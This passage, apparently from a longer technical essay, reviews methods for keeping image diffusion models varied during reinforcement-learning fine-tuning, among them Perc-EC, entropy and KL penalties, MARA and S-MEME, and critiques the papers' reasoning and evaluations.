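In a separate test, Tan and colleagues kept Perc-EC's procedure but used ordinary entropy in the reward. DINO diversity was 0.61, compared with 0.66 for perceptual entropy and 0.54 for plain Flow-GRPO. More than half of the gain over Flow-GRPO appeared with a bonus that should have no effect on average. Random variation in the bonus may have diluted PickScore's influence on the advantages and slowed training, or the runs may have differed by chance. The paper reports no error bars, so it is hard to tell which.

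The paper's headline figure is an overall score devised by the researchers, on which Perc-EC at λ = 0.10 gets 0.755 and Flow-GRPO gets 0.347. They rescale each measure so that the worst method in the table gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average the quality and diversity measures. A method's score therefore depends on which other methods are in the table. The original FLUX model scores 0.195 in one table and 0.285 in another, from identical measurements.

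### Other tests, and what people saw

The ordinary bonus also failed with DDPO. At a weight of 0.05, variety within each group of images still declined, and at 0.10 training quickly became unstable. Perc-EC preserved variety and still reached a high reward.

An entropy bonus with no gradient should not destabilise training, but the code that implements it can introduce a gradient. Suppose the code computes −log p with the new weights and averages it over images generated with the old weights. That average equals the constant entropy plus KL(p_old‖p), so maximising it pushes the policy away from its previous version. Tan and colleagues do not give this explanation, but it would account for the instability and perhaps for the lower aesthetic score on FLUX.

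In the user study, 20 graduate students and researchers familiar with image generation compared sets of images from Perc-EC and plain Flow-GRPO, without knowing which was which. They made 100 judgements on 20 pairs of sets.

| Question | Preferred Perc-EC | Preferred Flow-GRPO | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Diversity | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Quality | 38% | 43% | 19% |

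The gain in variety was easy to see. The difference in quality is too small to mean much with so few judgements. It does not support the idea that Perc-EC improves individual pictures, which the higher ImageReward and aesthetic scores at λ = 0.05 might suggest. The study did not include a model with a KL penalty.

Perc-EC adds only 1% to the time per update with PickScore's encoder and 3% with DINO's. It reached 0.97 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the rule-based GenEval reward, compared with the 0.95 that Liu and colleagues reported for Flow-GRPO. That comparison includes no measure of variety.

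### Is mode-seeking to blame?

Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to mode-seeking, a tendency to settle on one peak of a distribution that has several. For each update, they define a target p_A proportional to p_old·exp(A), where p_old is the policy before the update and A is the advantage. They prove that a policy gradient step increases

−KL(p‖p_A) + KL(p‖p_old)

Both divergences average over the policy's own output, which makes them reverse KL. Textbooks associate reverse KL with mode-seeking and forward KL with covering every mode.

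The identity is correct but explains little, because it only restates the ordinary objective. The log p terms in the two divergences cancel, leaving the average advantage minus a constant. Training maximises the expression, and the second divergence has a plus sign, so it pushes the policy away from its previous version rather than keeping it close, as Tan and colleagues claim it does. Variety collapses because nothing in the average advantage rewards variety, as Korbak and colleagues had already argued.

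*TMPO* (2026), a method for training diffusion models, rests on a similar objection to reverse KL. The paper concludes that a policy can collapse "without penalty", because any picture the policy never makes contributes zero to the reverse KL sum. But the missing probability has to go to other pictures, whose terms then grow. Dropping a picture that should make up a share q of the output adds a penalty of −log(1 − q), or 0.69 if the share is one half. TMPO instead minimises forward KL towards a target that gives every sampled denoising path some probability. If that divergence is below δ, no path's probability can be more than √(δ/2) from its target. This bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which also holds for reverse KL, although the paper says that reverse KL can't offer such a guarantee. Unlike reverse KL, forward KL becomes infinite if the policy drops a path altogether.

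In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute the textbook account that minimising reverse KL makes a model settle on a single peak of the target distribution. They argue that this happens only when the model is too simple to fit the target, as when one Gaussian is fitted to two separate peaks. A flexible model can match every peak by minimising either forward or reverse KL, so its variety depends on whether the target has several peaks. For a KL-penalised reward, the target is p*, proportional to p_ref·exp(r/β).

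The shape of the optimal distribution depends on β, the scale of the rewards and the reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting for language models, the optimal distribution makes the better output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A model that solves this problem perfectly will in practice produce only the better output. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of the same weight gives the same ratio, exp(0.1/0.001), because an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

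GRPO's reward scaling also changes the strength of the KL penalty, an effect neither paper discusses. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, s, and maximising r/s − β·KL is the same as maximising r − β·s·KL. As the images in a group become more alike, their scores usually do too, so the effective penalty, β·s, weakens when variety most needs protecting. Tan and colleagues found that the spread of rewards shrank during Flow-GRPO training.

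GX-Chen and colleagues have the better argument about the optimum, but real training stops short of it and learns only from the images it samples. Once a generator has stopped making beach portraits, there are none left to reinforce, and Tan and colleagues also mention this loss of unexplored regions. One of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that chance also affects which outputs survive. They rewarded a language model equally for answering "1" or "2", and all but one of the KL-penalised runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on "1", which the original model preferred. At the optimum, equal rewards leave the original odds unchanged, so the theory can't explain the runs that settled on the less likely answer.

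### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to fix the target by changing the reward. Their method, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), treats every output y above a reward threshold as good. It picks as an anchor, z, the good output that the reference model makes most often, and gives each good output the reward

r(z) + β·( log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(y) )

Putting this into the formula for p* cancels p_ref(y), so all good outputs become equally likely. In chatbot tests, MARA's answers were more varied than GRPO's and scored higher on a reward model not used in training. In molecule design, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the existing method.

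The researchers did not test MARA on images, where it would face two difficulties. The probability of a finished picture is impractical to compute, and MARA relies on the reward model to judge what is good. In the A/B/C example at β = 1, a threshold that accepts both the better picture, B, and the overrated artefact, C, raises the artefact's share from 4.7% to 35%, the same as B's. The mean true value falls from 0.46 to zero.

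*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward itself. On this view, a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by its probability. If training treats that probability as fixed, each update increases Σ r(x)·log p(x), which is highest when every outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. A KL penalty can then be used for other purposes, such as keeping the model close to its pre-trained behaviour. In the A/B/C example without a penalty, however, the output would stay varied but still be over-optimised, with the overrated artefact making up two thirds of it.

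### Raising the entropy of finished pictures

Entropy regularisation can work in a diffusion model if it applies to the finished pictures, because training can change their entropy. This is difficult because the entropy depends on log p(x), the log-probability of a finished picture. *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to overcome this difficulty.

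To raise entropy, a generator should make its rare pictures more often, so a suitable reward is −log p(x). Training methods that follow the reward's gradient need only −∇log p(x), not the value of the reward. This gradient is the negative of the score, which a diffusion model already estimates. The S-MEME algorithm uses it to fine-tune the model with a KL penalty of weight α, then repeats the process with the new model as the reference.

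If each round reached its optimum, the new distribution would be proportional to

p_old(x)·exp( −log p_old(x)/α ) = p_old(x)^(1 − 1/α)

At α = 1, the exponent is zero, so a single round makes every picture the original model could produce equally likely. Larger values flatten the distribution more gradually. At α = 2, the original shares of 70%, 29% and 1% in the A/B/C example become 57%, 37% and 7% after one round, and 47%, 37% and 16% after two. SEE-DPO's formula flattens its reference distribution similarly, but its fixed-width steps can't reproduce the flattened distribution.

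De Santi and colleagues also prove that S-MEME converges when each round is only approximate, provided the errors shrink fast enough. The proven rate is extremely slow, roughly proportional to 1/log log k after k rounds, so the theorem guarantees little for a run of practical length.

In a two-dimensional example with one dense and one sparse region, four rounds spread the samples much more evenly while keeping them within the original regions. The researchers then ran three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "A creative architecture," and the buildings became more complex and unusual. FID, which here measures distance from the original model's pictures, was 10.3 after the first round, 9.8 after the second and 19.2 after the third, while the CLIP score fell from 22.3 to 19.9. FID could also rise if the generator kept repeating one strange building, so it is not direct evidence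 of variety.

These experiments used no preference reward, so they do not show how well S-MEME would counter the collapse that reward training causes. A developer could in principle add the negative score to the gradient of a reward model and weight each term. But true entropy would still favour noisy pictures, because they come in many versions. The KL penalty in each round keeps S-MEME within the range of pictures the original model could produce, but that range includes failures, and flattening the distribution makes rare failures more common.
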